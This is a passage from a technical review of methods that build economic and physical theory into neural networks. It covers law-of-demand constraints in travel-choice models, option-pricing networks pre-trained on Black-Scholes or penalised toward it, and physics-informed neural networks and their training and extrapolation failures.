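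The Chicago result is weak evidence against hard constraints in general. The unconstrained hybrid already had a regularity of 1.000, so the constraint had no wrong signs to correct. The soft penalties worsened the fit by similar amounts, to between −1873.7 and −2003.9, although a penalty adds nothing to the loss once the network obeys the law. Differences in training may explain the result instead. The unconstrained hybrid fitted its training trips less well than the constrained one (−4847.9 against −4572.7), although removing a constraint should not prevent a model from fitting its training data. Its training probably stopped early or used different settings. This may have weakened its responses to time and cost, making it less overconfident on long trips.

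The full network with a soft penalty fitted better than every version of the hybrid in both cities' tests on costly trips. Feng and colleagues suggest that soft constraints may suit travellers who sometimes violate the law of demand, for instance because they take a high price as a sign of quality. But the full network was more flexible in every respect, and it beat every hybrid in these two tests even without a penalty. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the better fit came from the soft constraint and how much from the more flexible model.

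### Later work on the same surveys

Feng and colleagues did not constrain how a change in one mode's cost affects the other modes. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses these effects using the same two surveys. Its network uses a graph that links modes that depend on each other. A developer can draw the links by hand or let the network learn them. One version keeps the substitution pattern of a classical model in which travellers switch more readily within a group of similar modes. Across 370 configurations, the approach predicted choices better than the standard models.

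*Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) proposed generating artificial travellers and penalising the network when its predictions for them move in the wrong direction. A developer could use this method to check costs above the highest in the survey, where Feng and colleagues' networks had no penalty. *DIM* tested its penalty on ride-hailing trips in Chicago, but it constrained the effects of commuter and job numbers rather than prices, and the test trips were a random fifth of the data.

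The problem has also appeared in tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network trained in advance on a large collection of tables so that it can make predictions for a new table with little further training. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, tested one called Mitra on a sample of 10,000 London trips. It predicted the chosen mode for 74.2 per cent of the test trips, against 69.8 per cent for a logit. But when they raised a mode's cost, its predicted probability fell on only 50.8 per cent of trips. They suggest that costlier trips may attract wealthier travellers with strong preferences for one mode, so that a high cost indicates who is travelling.

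Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, then used all 81,086 London trips, dividing them at random for most tests. When they raised the cost of driving by 10 per cent, Mitra's predicted share of driving still moved in the wrong direction despite the larger training set. It rose by 0.98 percentage points, while the logit's fell by 0.29.

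Their remedy is a two-stage hybrid. They first fit a logit with negative time and cost coefficients and freeze it. They then train a small network that adds a correction to each utility, based on Mitra's predicted probabilities for that trip. When an analyst changes a cost, Mitra's original predictions stay fixed, so only the logit responds and the effect of cost always has the right sign. The table shows accuracy on the random test trips for the hybrid and two other models with hard constraints.

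| Model | Chosen mode ranked first | Law of demand guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra | 74.2% | No |
| Logit corrected with Mitra's predictions | 72.9% | Yes, if Mitra's predictions stay fixed |
| TasteNet | 72.4% | Yes |
| Logit | 70.8% | Yes |
| Network with non-negative weights | 52.6% | Yes |

The corrected logit also did better than the plain one on households not in the training data, with 73.2 per cent against 71.7. The last row suggests that hard constraints on a whole network can hurt its performance. The same design roughly matched the logit on two other data sets, so its poor London result may come from details of the set-up. One possible reason is the restriction to convex functions, which Runje and Shankaranarayana designed their layer to avoid.

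The guarantee for the corrected logit depends on how the analyst calculates the effect of a higher cost. If Mitra makes a new prediction at the higher cost, the predicted share of driving moves in the wrong direction in eight of ten runs. The guarantee also covers only the sign of the price response, because its size comes almost entirely from the logit. When Wang and colleagues trained the logit and the correction together, accuracy was about as good, but the London cost coefficient shrank from −0.155 to −0.056. As in the shop example, very different price effects fitted the data about equally well.

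Even for the plain logit, the two papers by Wang and colleagues give very different values of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Transport planners often calculate this by dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient. For public transport in London, the logit fitted to 10,000 trips gave £1.76 an hour, and the one fitted to the full survey gave £19.80. Both have negative coefficients for time and cost, so both satisfy the sign constraint. A rail scheme that saved passengers a million hours a year would be worth £1.76 million a year by the first estimate and £19.8 million by the second.

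## Option prices: training on a theory before training on the market

The law of demand gives only the direction of a price effect, but some economic theories give sizes as well. The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, gives a price in dollars for an option, a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. An option to buy is a call, an option to sell is a put, and the agreed price is the strike. For a call on a stock index, the formula is

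C = S · Φ(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where S is the index, K is the strike, T is the time left in years, r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the index moves in a year. Φ(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d. If the index and the strike are both 100, the option has three months to run and the interest rate is zero, a volatility of 0.2 gives a price of 3.99. A volatility of 0.3 gives 5.98.

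Black and Scholes assumed that volatility is constant. Running their formula backwards from an option's market price gives the volatility that matches that price, known as the implied volatility. If the assumption held, every option on the same index would have the same implied volatility. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts on the S&P 500 index with 10 to 60 days to expiry had an average implied volatility of 0.12 for strikes up to 28 per cent above the index, 0.50 for strikes up to 22 per cent below it, and 0.73 for strikes 22 to 39 per cent below.

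So the formula is a misspecified law, one that holds only approximately. It is still useful because it gives a plausible price for any strike, date and volatility, including combinations nobody has traded, and the price moves in the right direction as each one changes.

### Simulated prices first, real prices second

Chen and colleagues used the Black-Scholes formula to pre-train a network with 16 hidden layers and about 7,800 weights. They generated 800,000 artificial puts by drawing the index, strike, time to expiry, interest rate, dividend yield and volatility at random from wide ranges, and calculated the price of each with the formula. The training loss penalised errors in the price and in its slopes with respect to the index and volatility. The network had ten other inputs that the formula does not use, such as recent trading volume and the ratio of puts to calls. In the artificial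 data these were random numbers unrelated to the price.

They then fine-tuned the network on real prices. The step size was a tenth of the one that worked best for an ordinary network, and training stopped once the error on held-out contracts had risen twice in a row. Both choices keep the weights close to the values learned from the theory. The volatility input was the previous day's VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days.

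The real data were 27.8 million daily records of S&P 500 puts. For each quarter from 2001 to early 2023, the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained network on the previous three months and tested it on that quarter. The unconstrained baseline was the same network, trained on the same data but starting from random weights. They also tested the Heston model, a later theory in which volatility varies at random, and refitted it every quarter.

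The error is the gap between the implied volatilities of the predicted price and the market price. The table gives the quarterly median error, averaged over all quarters. An error of 0.04 means the network priced a typical option as if volatility were, say, 0.24 instead of 0.20.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained on Black-Scholes, then fine-tuned | 0.0394 |
| Same network without theory | 0.1215 |
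| Without theory, trained on all data since 2000 | 0.0756 |
| Without theory, starting from the previous quarter's weights | 0.0411 |
| Without theory, only the six Black-Scholes inputs | 0.0703 |
| Simulated and real prices in one training set | 0.1122 |
| Penalty for departing from Black-Scholes | 0.0977 |
| Pre-trained on looser price limits, then fine-tuned | 0.0661 |
| Heston model | 0.3403 |

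The pre-trained network's error was 32.4 per cent of the baseline's. Chen and colleagues report that it was 9.3 per cent of the Heston model's, although the averages in the table give 11.6 per cent. The Heston model's error grew after 2008, partly because more of the traded options were close to expiry. Its best-fitting parameters also change over time, a known weakness of such models. In *Deep surrogates for finance*, Chen, Didisheim and Scheidegger (2026) built a measure of this instability and linked it to how hard options are to trade.

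Pre-training also made the results less sensitive to a shortage of data. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained on a random tenth of each quarter's training data, the baseline's error rose by 0.1125 on average and the pre-trained network's by 0.0235. They also retrained both networks with different random seeds in four quarters, including the last quarter of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. In that quarter, the middle half of the baseline's errors spanned 0.135, more than its average error over the whole period, while the middle half of the pre-trained network's errors spanned 0.007.

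### How much of the gain comes from the theory

The baseline started from random weights every quarter and had only three months of data. A trading firm would not normally discard its old network each quarter. When Chen and colleagues let the baseline start from the previous quarter's weights, its error fell from 0.1215 to 0.0411, only about 4 per cent above the pre-trained network's. The gap was visible for the first eight to ten years and then narrowed. The theory therefore substituted for several years of market data, which is valuable for a new product with no history but much less so for a firm that has traded the same options for a decade.

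Pre-training on looser price limits also helped. A put cannot be worth more than its discounted strike or less than the discounted profit from exercising it at expiry. Outside these limits, a trader could make money without risk. In the earlier example, with the index and strike at 100 and no interest, the limits are 0 and 100. Chen and colleagues pre-trained on artificial prices drawn at random between the limits. Such prices average 50 in the example, while the Black-Scholes price is about 4, yet this pre-training still cut the baseline's error by 46 per cent. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from starting with any reasonable surface and moving away from it slowly. The remaining improvement, from 0.0661 to 0.0394, is better evidence for the Black-Scholes formula itself.

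The choice of inputs also accounts for some of the difference. Giving the baseline only the six inputs in the formula cut its error by 42 per cent, because it had fewer irrelevant patterns to fit. The same restriction hardly affected the pre-trained network on average, but it raised that network's error from 0.17 to 0.44 in the last quarter of 2008, so the extra inputs mattered in the crisis.

Simply mixing the 800,000 artificial options with the real ones barely helped. The artificial options dominated the training set, so the network behaved too much like the formula. Chen and colleagues then tried many proportions of artificial to real data. The best proportion for each quarter gave an error of 0.0420, but nobody could have known it in advance. Using the previous quarter's best proportion gave 0.1085, so how much weight the theory deserved evidently changed from one quarter to the next.

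### Calm markets and turbulent ones

Chen and colleagues also found that the pre-trained network's lead over the baseline was larger when volatility had been high for the past 60 days, and when volatility had risen above its level in the training months. The lead grew with the distance between an option's inputs and the training data, using a measure that accounts for correlations between inputs. We would expect this pattern if the theory helps most out-of-distribution.

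The pattern is real but weak, since all these factors together explained less than 1.5 per cent of the variation in the lead across 23 million daily records. Some of the explanations were also made after the results were known. The lead was smaller for options within two weeks of expiry, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the formula being least accurate there. It was largest for puts with strikes far below the index, where the formula is also inaccurate, and they attribute this to scarce and noisy prices. Both accounts are plausible, but neither would have predicted both results.

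Measuring error in terms of implied volatility may contribute to the large lead on puts with low strikes. When the index is at 100, a three-month put with a strike of 70 is worth almost nothing under Black-Scholes at a volatility of 0.2 and about 4 cents at 0.3. A pricing error of 4 cents on this put therefore counts as an error of about 0.1 in implied volatility, compared with 0.002 for a put with a strike of 100.

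### Why a wrong law can still help

Statisticians explain results like these with the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the exercise with fresh data. Variance is the part of the error that comes from the particular data collected.

Suppose an option is really worth 5. The theory gives 4, so it has a bias of 1. An estimate from a handful of recorded trades is right on average but has a variance of 4, which means that it typically misses by 2. If an analyst blends the two and gives the theory a weight of w, the expected squared error is

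w² · 1 + (1 − w)² · 4.

The error is 4 using the trades alone and 1 using the theory alone. The best blend puts a weight of w = 0.8 on the theory and has an error of 0.8, so combining the wrong theory with the noisy trades is better than using either alone. With ten times as many trades, the variance falls to 0.4 and the best weight on the theory falls to 0.29. Keeping the weight at 0.8 would then give an error of 0.66, worse than the 0.4 from ignoring the theory.

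Chen and colleagues ran a controlled version of this trade-off. They generated data from

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + noise

and pre-trained a network on a theory that replaced the last term with (1 − m)x₁x₂. At m = 0 the theory is exact, and at m = 1 it misses the interaction between the two inputs completely. They then fine-tuned on 100 or 1,000 real examples, with little noise or a lot. The pre-trained network beat an ordinary one over a wide range of m. With 100 very noisy examples, it won even at m = 1. With more or cleaner data, it sometimes lost as m approached 1, a result known as negative transfer. A standard technique that pulls all the weights towards zero, rather than towards a theory, improved the ordinary network by less than 2.5 per cent.

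The pre-trained network's advantage was larger when all the training points lay inside a circle of radius 1 and the test points lay outside it. Inside the circle, x₁x₂ never exceeds 0.5, so it is hard to detect, but at the point (2, 2) it equals 4. A half-right theory supplies 2 of that 4 before the network has been given any data. The pre-trained network did better at every value of m in three of the four set-ups, and in the fourth it did worse only when m was close to 1.

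### Fitting the network and the theory together

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data*, put the theory in the training loss instead. Their method, SKINN, adds a penalty on the squared gap between the network's price and the theory's price at collocation points, which are chosen inputs that need not have a recorded price. Gradient descent tunes the theory's own unknowns, such as the volatility in Black-Scholes, at the same time as the network's weights, so an analyst does not have to estimate them beforehand.

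Cao and colleagues work out what such a network converges to with unlimited data, if it is flexible enough and the collocation points resemble the recorded ones:

f(x) = (average market price at x + λ · theory's price at x) / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. With a true value of 5, a theory price of 4 and λ = 4, the network settles on 4.2, however many trades it trains on. This is the blend from the earlier example with w = 0.8. In a simplified case, Cao and colleagues show that the best λ is the variance of the noise in the data divided by the variance of the theory's errors, so λ should shrink as the data become less noisy. This penalty is riskier than a sign constraint because it pulls on every price that differs from the theory's, whereas a sign constraint has no effect on a network that already obeys it.

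Cao and colleagues tested SKINN on S&P 500 calls from 1996 to 2022. Each network trained on three months of prices, then priced options in each of the next two months. The window moved forward one month at a time, 317 times. They compared the methods' pricing errors using a statistical test of whether one forecaster is reliably better than another.

One month ahead, the plain network beat Black-Scholes and a version of it in which volatility depends on strike and date. Only four of the eight SKINN versions in the main comparison beat the plain network at the 5 per cent significance level. Two months ahead, the plain network did worse than all four classical models, including Heston and an extension of it that allows sudden jumps. All eight SKINN versions beat the plain network, and all but one also beat Black-Scholes. Overall, Cao and colleagues report that SKINNs reduced error by 10 to 15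 per cent compared with the leading networks without theory.

In forecasts two months ahead, the advantage of the SKINN version with Black-Scholes over the plain network also grew as the VIX rose. The fitted line shows no advantage at a VIX of 12, and one about three and a half times as large at a VIX of 40 as at 20. The VIX explained only 7 per cent of the variation in that advantage.

The plain network did worse than the Heston model. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose plain network had about a third of Heston's error. The error measures probably explain some of the difference. Cao and colleagues measured errors in price, which gives most weight to expensive options, while errors in implied volatility are most sensitive to cheap ones. The two studies also used different contracts, networks and test periods. Whether a network "beats theory" at pricing options therefore depends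 on which options matter to the user.

### The right shape but the wrong slope

Banks also need to hedge the options they sell. A bank that sells a call can buy some of the index, so that if the index rises, its gain on the index offsets its loss on the call. The right amount to hold per call is delta, the slope of the call's price with respect to the index. In the earlier example delta is 0.52, so a rise of 1 in the index adds about 0.52 to the call's value. A bank that held only 0.34 units of the index per call would lose about 0.18 on each call from that rise.

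Cao and colleagues computed each network's delta by automatic differentiation. They compared SKINN with a network trained under general shape constraints, which hold under almost any theory of options. A call's price should fall at a slowing rate as the strike rises, and it should rise with the time left to expiry. The constraints were soft and worked like PREIG's penalty on slopes of the wrong sign.

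This network hedged significantly worse than the plain one in the first month, and no better in the second. One reason is that the constraints say little about size. Doubling both the index and the strike doubles a call's price, and it follows that

delta = (C − K · slope with respect to strike) / S.

In the example, the true slope with respect to the strike is −0.48, which gives a delta of 0.52. A slope of −0.30 also has the correct sign but gives a delta of 0.34. Requiring the slope to flatten as the strike rises links the slopes at different strikes but does not fix any of them. Unstable training may also have contributed to the error. The penalty uses derivatives of the network's output, including a second derivative, and Cao and colleagues partly attribute the poor results to the instability that such terms can cause. They found the same problem in a physics-informed network (PINN) built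 on the Black-Scholes differential equation.

All eight SKINN versions hedged better than the PINN and every network without a specific pricing theory. The two that hedged best used the simplest theories, Black-Scholes and its extension with varying volatility, and they beat the classical models in both months. Neither had beaten the plain network at pricing one month ahead, so networks with similar price accuracy can have different slopes.

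### Penalty or pre-training

Each team reports that its own method beats the other's, but neither tested the rival in its strongest form.

Chen and colleagues added a Black-Scholes penalty to their network's loss. This reduced the error from the baseline's 0.1215 to 0.0977, still much worse than with pre-training. Their penalty used a fixed formula with the previous day's VIX as the volatility for every contract, whereas SKINN tunes the volatility during training. In the main text, they report setting the penalty's weight to the ratio of simulated to real examples, which let them skip tuning, but in the appendix they report choosing it by search. If they did not tune it, a better weight might have narrowed the gap with pre-training.

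Cao and colleagues pre-trained networks on the Heston model and fine-tuned them on market data in four ways. SKINN beat all four, but the pre-trained networks may not have had enough training, since they improved with more of it and the best one trained the longest. The fine-tuning steps were about a seventeenth of the size that Chen and colleagues used. Three of the four versions could change only the last two of the six layers, and the one that could change all six made only six passes through the data. Cao and colleagues did not test a network that could change every layer and trained until its validation error stopped falling, as Chen and colleagues did.

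If the theory is wrong, a penalty with a fixed weight keeps pulling the network towards it wherever the penalty applies, even where the data clearly contradict the theory. Pre-training only sets the starting point, so later training on the data can move the network away from the theory. The theory's influence then lasts mainly where the data provide no information, as in the two-season shop.

Pre-training has no explicit weight to choose, which Chen and colleagues count as an advantage, but the step size and the stopping rule have a similar effect. When they varied the step size, the pre-trained network's error was lowest at an intermediate value. The network stays close to Black-Scholes if the steps are too small and loses what it learned from the formula if they are too large.

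### Lotteries in new groups of people

Option markets supply fresh data every day, so an analyst can retrain often, but economists frequently have to apply a model to people or choices for which they have no data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested whether economic theories predict better in such cases than flexible prediction methods do. They did not build the theories into a network, so the study is evidence about the value of a theory's structure rather than about ways of combining theory with machine learning.

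They collected data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Participants had stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of a lottery, such as a 10 per cent chance of winning $100. The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat small chances as larger than they are. Prospect theory replaces a probability p with a weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

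With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.176. A person who values money in proportion to its amount would therefore value a 10 per cent chance of $100 at $17.60, although it pays $10 on average. The flexible methods were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar past cases.

In a later version, Andrews and colleagues report that both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups when trained and tested on the same group. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the new group. Over the middle 90 per cent of these tests, the ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest did about as well as prospect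 theory in the easy cases but much worse in the bad ones.

The flexible methods did worse mainly when the lotteries changed. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the difference between the methods almost disappeared, which suggests that memorising the quirks of one group of people was not the main problem. New lotteries can be a problem because, for example, a random forest predicts by averaging answers in its training data. If no one in those data asked for more than $100, it can never predict more than $100, even for a 50 per cent chance of $1,000. Prospect theory can predict more because it applies the same formula to any prize.

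This agrees with the option studies, in which theory helped most when the inputs moved away from the training data. Predicting outcomes under a new policy is harder still. In their main analysis, Andrews and colleagues assume that the new group comes from the same wider population of groups as the old ones, and they note that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet that assumption.

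Tuning the flexible methods by their accuracy on held-out answers from the training group, as most developers would, made them do worse on new groups than they did with their default settings.

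## Heat, waves and flow: penalising departures from a differential equation

The Black-Scholes formula gives an option's price directly. Many laws of physics instead give the rate at which something changes, so they take the form of differential equations. Under Newton's law of cooling, for example, a hot drink cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's:

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

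T is the drink's temperature, R is the room's, t is the time in minutes and k is the cooling rate. Unlike PREIG, a physics-informed neural network (PINN) in the strict sense trains with a penalty for departing from an equation like this one.

### Cooling coffee

Suppose a cup of coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, with a cooling rate of 0.05 per minute, and someone measures its temperature for ten minutes. The equation has the exact solution

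T = 20 + 70e^(−0.05t),

so after ten minutes the coffee is at 62.5 °C and cooling by 2.12 °C a minute. An ordinary network can fit these readings closely, but they do not determine how its curve continues. If the curve carries on in a straight line from its slope at ten minutes, it reaches about −44 °C after an hour. The law gives 23.5 °C. A sign constraint would not catch this error, because coffee does cool and the straight line always falls.

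Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, proposed the PINN, and published it in a journal in 2019. For the coffee, their network would take the time as its input and give the temperature as its output, so the trained network is itself the solution of the equation. Automatic differentiation, which gave PREIG the slope with respect to price, here gives the slope with respect to time, T′. The residual is the amount by which the network departs from the equation at a given moment:

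r(t) = T′(t) + 0.05(T(t) − 20)

The training loss then has two parts:

L = (1/N) Σ (T(tᵢ) − Tᵢ)² + (1/M) Σ r(tⱼ)²

The first part compares the network's predictions with the N measured temperatures Tᵢ. The second averages the squared residual over M collocation points, which here are times that need not have a reading. The table shows the result of the check if the network's prediction continues in a straight line after ten minutes.

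| Minutes | Temperature under the law (°C) | Straight line (°C) | Line's change per minute | Change the law requires at the line's temperature | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5 | 62.5 | −2.12 | −2.12 | 0 |
| 20 | 45.8 | 41.2 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| 30 | 35.6 | 20.0 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 60 | 23.5 | −43.7 | −2.12 | +3.18 | −5.31 |

At 30 minutes the line crosses room temperature while still falling, although coffee at room temperature should stop cooling. If all the collocation points lie in the first ten minutes, these departures add nothing to the loss. If the points cover the whole hour, the squared residuals raise the loss, and gradient descent bends the curve to reduce them. Only one curve starts at 90 °C and satisfies the law throughout, so a well-trained network predicts 23.5 °C at one hour, 50 minutes after the last reading.

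After the last collocation point, the network is unconstrained again. If it continues in a straight line from its slope at one hour, it predicts 13 °C at two hours, 7 degrees colder than the room, whereas the law gives 20.2 °C.

### Solving an equation and finding its coefficients

Raissi and colleagues used PINNs for two tasks. In the first, the equation is fully known and the network only has to solve it. Problems in both space and time need a partial differential equation, which relates changes over time to changes from place to place. They also need the starting state and the conditions at the edges, which replace the measurements in the first part of the loss.

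Their main example was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens into a nearly vertical front. They trained the network on 100 data points from the starting state and the edges, and on 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute of training on one graphics processor, its error was 0.07 per cent of the size of the solution. Results were less reliable with the same 100 data points but fewer collocation points. The error was 7 per cent with 2,000 collocation points and 27 per cent with 4,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

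In the second task, the form of the equation is known, but its coefficients must be estimated from measurements. As in SKINN, gradient descent adjusts these coefficients along with the weights. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)*, took 2,000 scattered values from an exact solution of Burgers' equation and recovered its two coefficients with errors of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. With 10 per cent random noise added to the data, the errors were 0.1 and 6.4 per cent.

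They also simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder and gave the network 5,000 velocity measurements but no pressures. The network recovered one coefficient to within 0.1 per cent and the other to within 5 per cent, and it reproduced the pattern of pressure around the cylinder. It could not determine the overall level of the pressure, and more velocity data would not help, because the equations contain only differences in pressure between places.

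Even when the data identify a coefficient, a small measurement error can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the coffee's cooling rate and the room's temperature are both unknown. Exact readings at 0, 5 and 10 minutes (90.0, 74.5 and 62.5 °C) determine both. But if the thermometer reads half a degree too high at five minutes, the cooling curve through the three readings gives a room temperature of about −3 °C and a coffee temperature of 8.5 °C after an hour. If the room's temperature is known, the same faulty reading changes the one-hour prediction by less than half a degree.

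### When a coefficient is wrong

The data in these tests came from the equations, so the laws were exactly right. Suppose someone enters the wrong cooling rate for the coffee, 0.03. A network that receives only the starting temperature and this equation can reduce its loss to almost zero while predicting 31.6 °C after an hour. Adding the ten minutes of readings would reveal the error, because the wrong rate gives 71.9 °C at ten minutes and the thermometer shows 62.5 °C. The loss then cannot reach zero, but the later predictions still follow the wrong rate, and the network ends the hour somewhere between 29 and 32 °C.

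McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks on standard problems without measurements, using equations with wrong parameter values. For a fluid in a box with a sliding lid, they changed the Reynolds number, which sets how strongly the fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity, by 5 to 100 per cent. The resulting flows differed from those of correctly specified networks by 26 to 71 per cent, but the training loss was about the same. With a 50 per cent error and a short training run, the wrong equation gave the lower loss. Some of the difference in the flows may come from randomness in training. On Burgers' equation, after a short run, changing only the random starting weights of a correctly specified network altered the solution more than a 50 per cent parameter error did.

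They propose a check that needs only the trained network. For the coffee, it would estimate the rate that best matches the network's own curve:

k̂ = −Σ T′(T − 20) / Σ (T − 20)²

For a network trained with a rate of 0.03, the check gives about 0.03, which an analyst can compare with the rate in the documentation. On Burgers' equation, the check wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every error of 2 per cent or more. It would catch a typing mistake or a confusion of units. If the documentation contains the wrong rate, the check will miss the error, and only measurements of the coffee can reveal it.

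### Why training fails on simple equations

A correct equation does not guarantee a correct solution either. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which moves a pattern sideways at speed β without changing its shape. The starting pattern was sin(x), so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The networks solved the equation at low speeds, but above a speed of 10 the error approached 100 per cent, which is what a network that predicted zero everywhere would score.

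They found similar failures with a reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), in which a quantity grows and then levels off at 1. At high growth rates the network gave the same value everywhere. When they added diffusion, which spreads the quantity out, the error reached 93 per cent in one case.

Zero satisfies both equations exactly, so a network can satisfy them almost everywhere by predicting zero. Only the starting state rules this out. The convection loss is also much more sensitive to some errors than to others. At a speed of 30, a ripple of 0.01 sin(10x) in the prediction adds about 4.5 to the average squared residual, compared with 0.005 at a speed of 1. A much larger error of 0.5 sin(x − 30t), which travels with the pattern, adds nothing to the residual and only about 0.125 to the loss, through the comparison with the starting state.

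Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Gradient descent has to take very small steps to avoid overshooting on the ripples, and these steps do little to reduce the errors that matter more. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the loss became more irregular as the speed or the penalty weight increased. A lower weight made the loss smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation. Cao and colleagues suspected a related instability in their option-pricing PINN.

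Two changes to the training procedure helped, with no change to the network. The first was to train at a low speed and then raise it in stages, starting each stage from the weights learned in the previous one. The second was to solve the equation over a short stretch of time, then use the final state as the starting state for the next stretch.

| Problem | Change in training | Error before | Error after |
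|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 20 | Raise the speed in stages | 75% | 1.0% |
| Convection, speed 30 | Raise the speed in stages | 90% | 2.0% |
| Convection, speed 40 | Raise the speed in stages | 96% | 5.3% |
| Reaction with weaker diffusion (ν = 2) | Solve in short stretches | 51% | 1.2% |
| Reaction with stronger diffusion (ν = 5) | Solve in short stretches | 94% | 2.4% |

Since the same networks could represent the solutions, Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in training.

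### Newer explanations and training methods

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Most networks train with numbers of about seven significant digits, and *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that training stalls because this rounding is too coarse. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that the network satisfies the equation at the collocation points but violates it between them. On the convection problem, for example, a network can match sin(x) at the start and drop to zero before the first row of collocation points, so the loss does not measure the drop. PREIG's penalty could miss a wavy demand curve in the same way.

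Their evidence is that, in the failed runs, the loss fell at the training points but stayed high at 10,000 additional random points. Higher precision alone did not prevent this. On a wave equation, a high-precision network that succeeds with 10,201 collocation points failed with 144. It succeeded with 144 when they added a penalty on how sharply the residual changes from place to place. The penalty stops the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points.

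The table gives the errors of high-precision networks with and without this penalty. The networks without it used more than 10,000 points.

| Equation | Error without the penalty | Error with the penalty | Points used with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 50 | 0.72% | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 5.0% | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 0.81% | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen-Cahn (a model of how two materials separate) | 5.5% | 0.04% | 4,396 |

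Overfitting probably does not explain every failure. Andersen and Matsubara themselves attribute the trouble with the Allen-Cahn equation to slow optimisation, because the loss at new points closely followed the loss at the training points. Krishnapriyan and colleagues fixed the convection problem by changing only the starting weights, which suggests that the path training takes also matters.

Other recent work improves accuracy by changing how the weights are adjusted. The optimiser SOAP rescales its steps to suit ill-conditioned problems. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) reports that SOAP has reached state-of-the-art accuracy on ten benchmark equations, each with fixed coefficients. Qadeer and Stinis (2026), in *Improving the accuracy of physics-informed neural networks via last-layer retraining*,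 added a step after training that looks for the best combination of the functions the network has learned. This step reduced errors by four to five orders of magnitude.

These gains are hard to compare. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) divide PINN training into four parts: the choice of collocation points, the weights on the parts of the loss, the architecture and the optimiser. They argue that many benchmarks vary one part and leave the others at outdated defaults, so a method that wins there may not win in an up-to-date set-up. They also describe a study that combined a new way of choosing points with a particular loss weighting and higher precision, so it is impossible to tell which of the three produced the improvement. PREIG's extra tuning steps raised the same difficulty. The *PINNeval* protocol requires researchers to report all four parts, the numerical precision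 and the running time.

### Beyond the last collocation point

All these training results are for times that the collocation points cover. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained PINNs on four equations up to time 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The networks extrapolated almost perfectly on the diffusion and diffusion-reaction equations but badly on the Burgers and Allen-Cahn equations. On Burgers' equation, a standard network's error was 0.3 per cent inside the training window and 53 per cent beyond it.

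Once a network fitted the training window, using a larger network, more points or longer training did not improve predictions beyond that window. Even on the easier equations, the error grew exponentially with time after the window ended.

Earlier researchers had suspected that high frequencies, meaning rapid wiggles in the solution, caused the failures. Any pattern across space is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum is the amount of each. Fesser and colleagues tested this with artificial solutions made of up to 20 sine waves, all shrinking at the same rate, and sufficiently large PINNs extrapolated them well. On Burgers' equation, networks designed to capture high frequencies did no better than standard ones, with errors of 54 to 80 per cent beyond the window, and most of the error was in the low frequencies.

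The difficult equations were those whose solutions changed their mix of frequencies. The solution of the diffusion equation tested is e^(−t) sin(πx), a single sine wave that keeps its shape as it shrinks, so a network trained on the first half of the process has already been trained on the shape it needs for the second half. Under Burgers' equation, the smooth starting wave steepens into a front, which requires a different mix of sine waves, and the network does not predict the change. The pattern is clear, but it rests on four equations and some variations of them.

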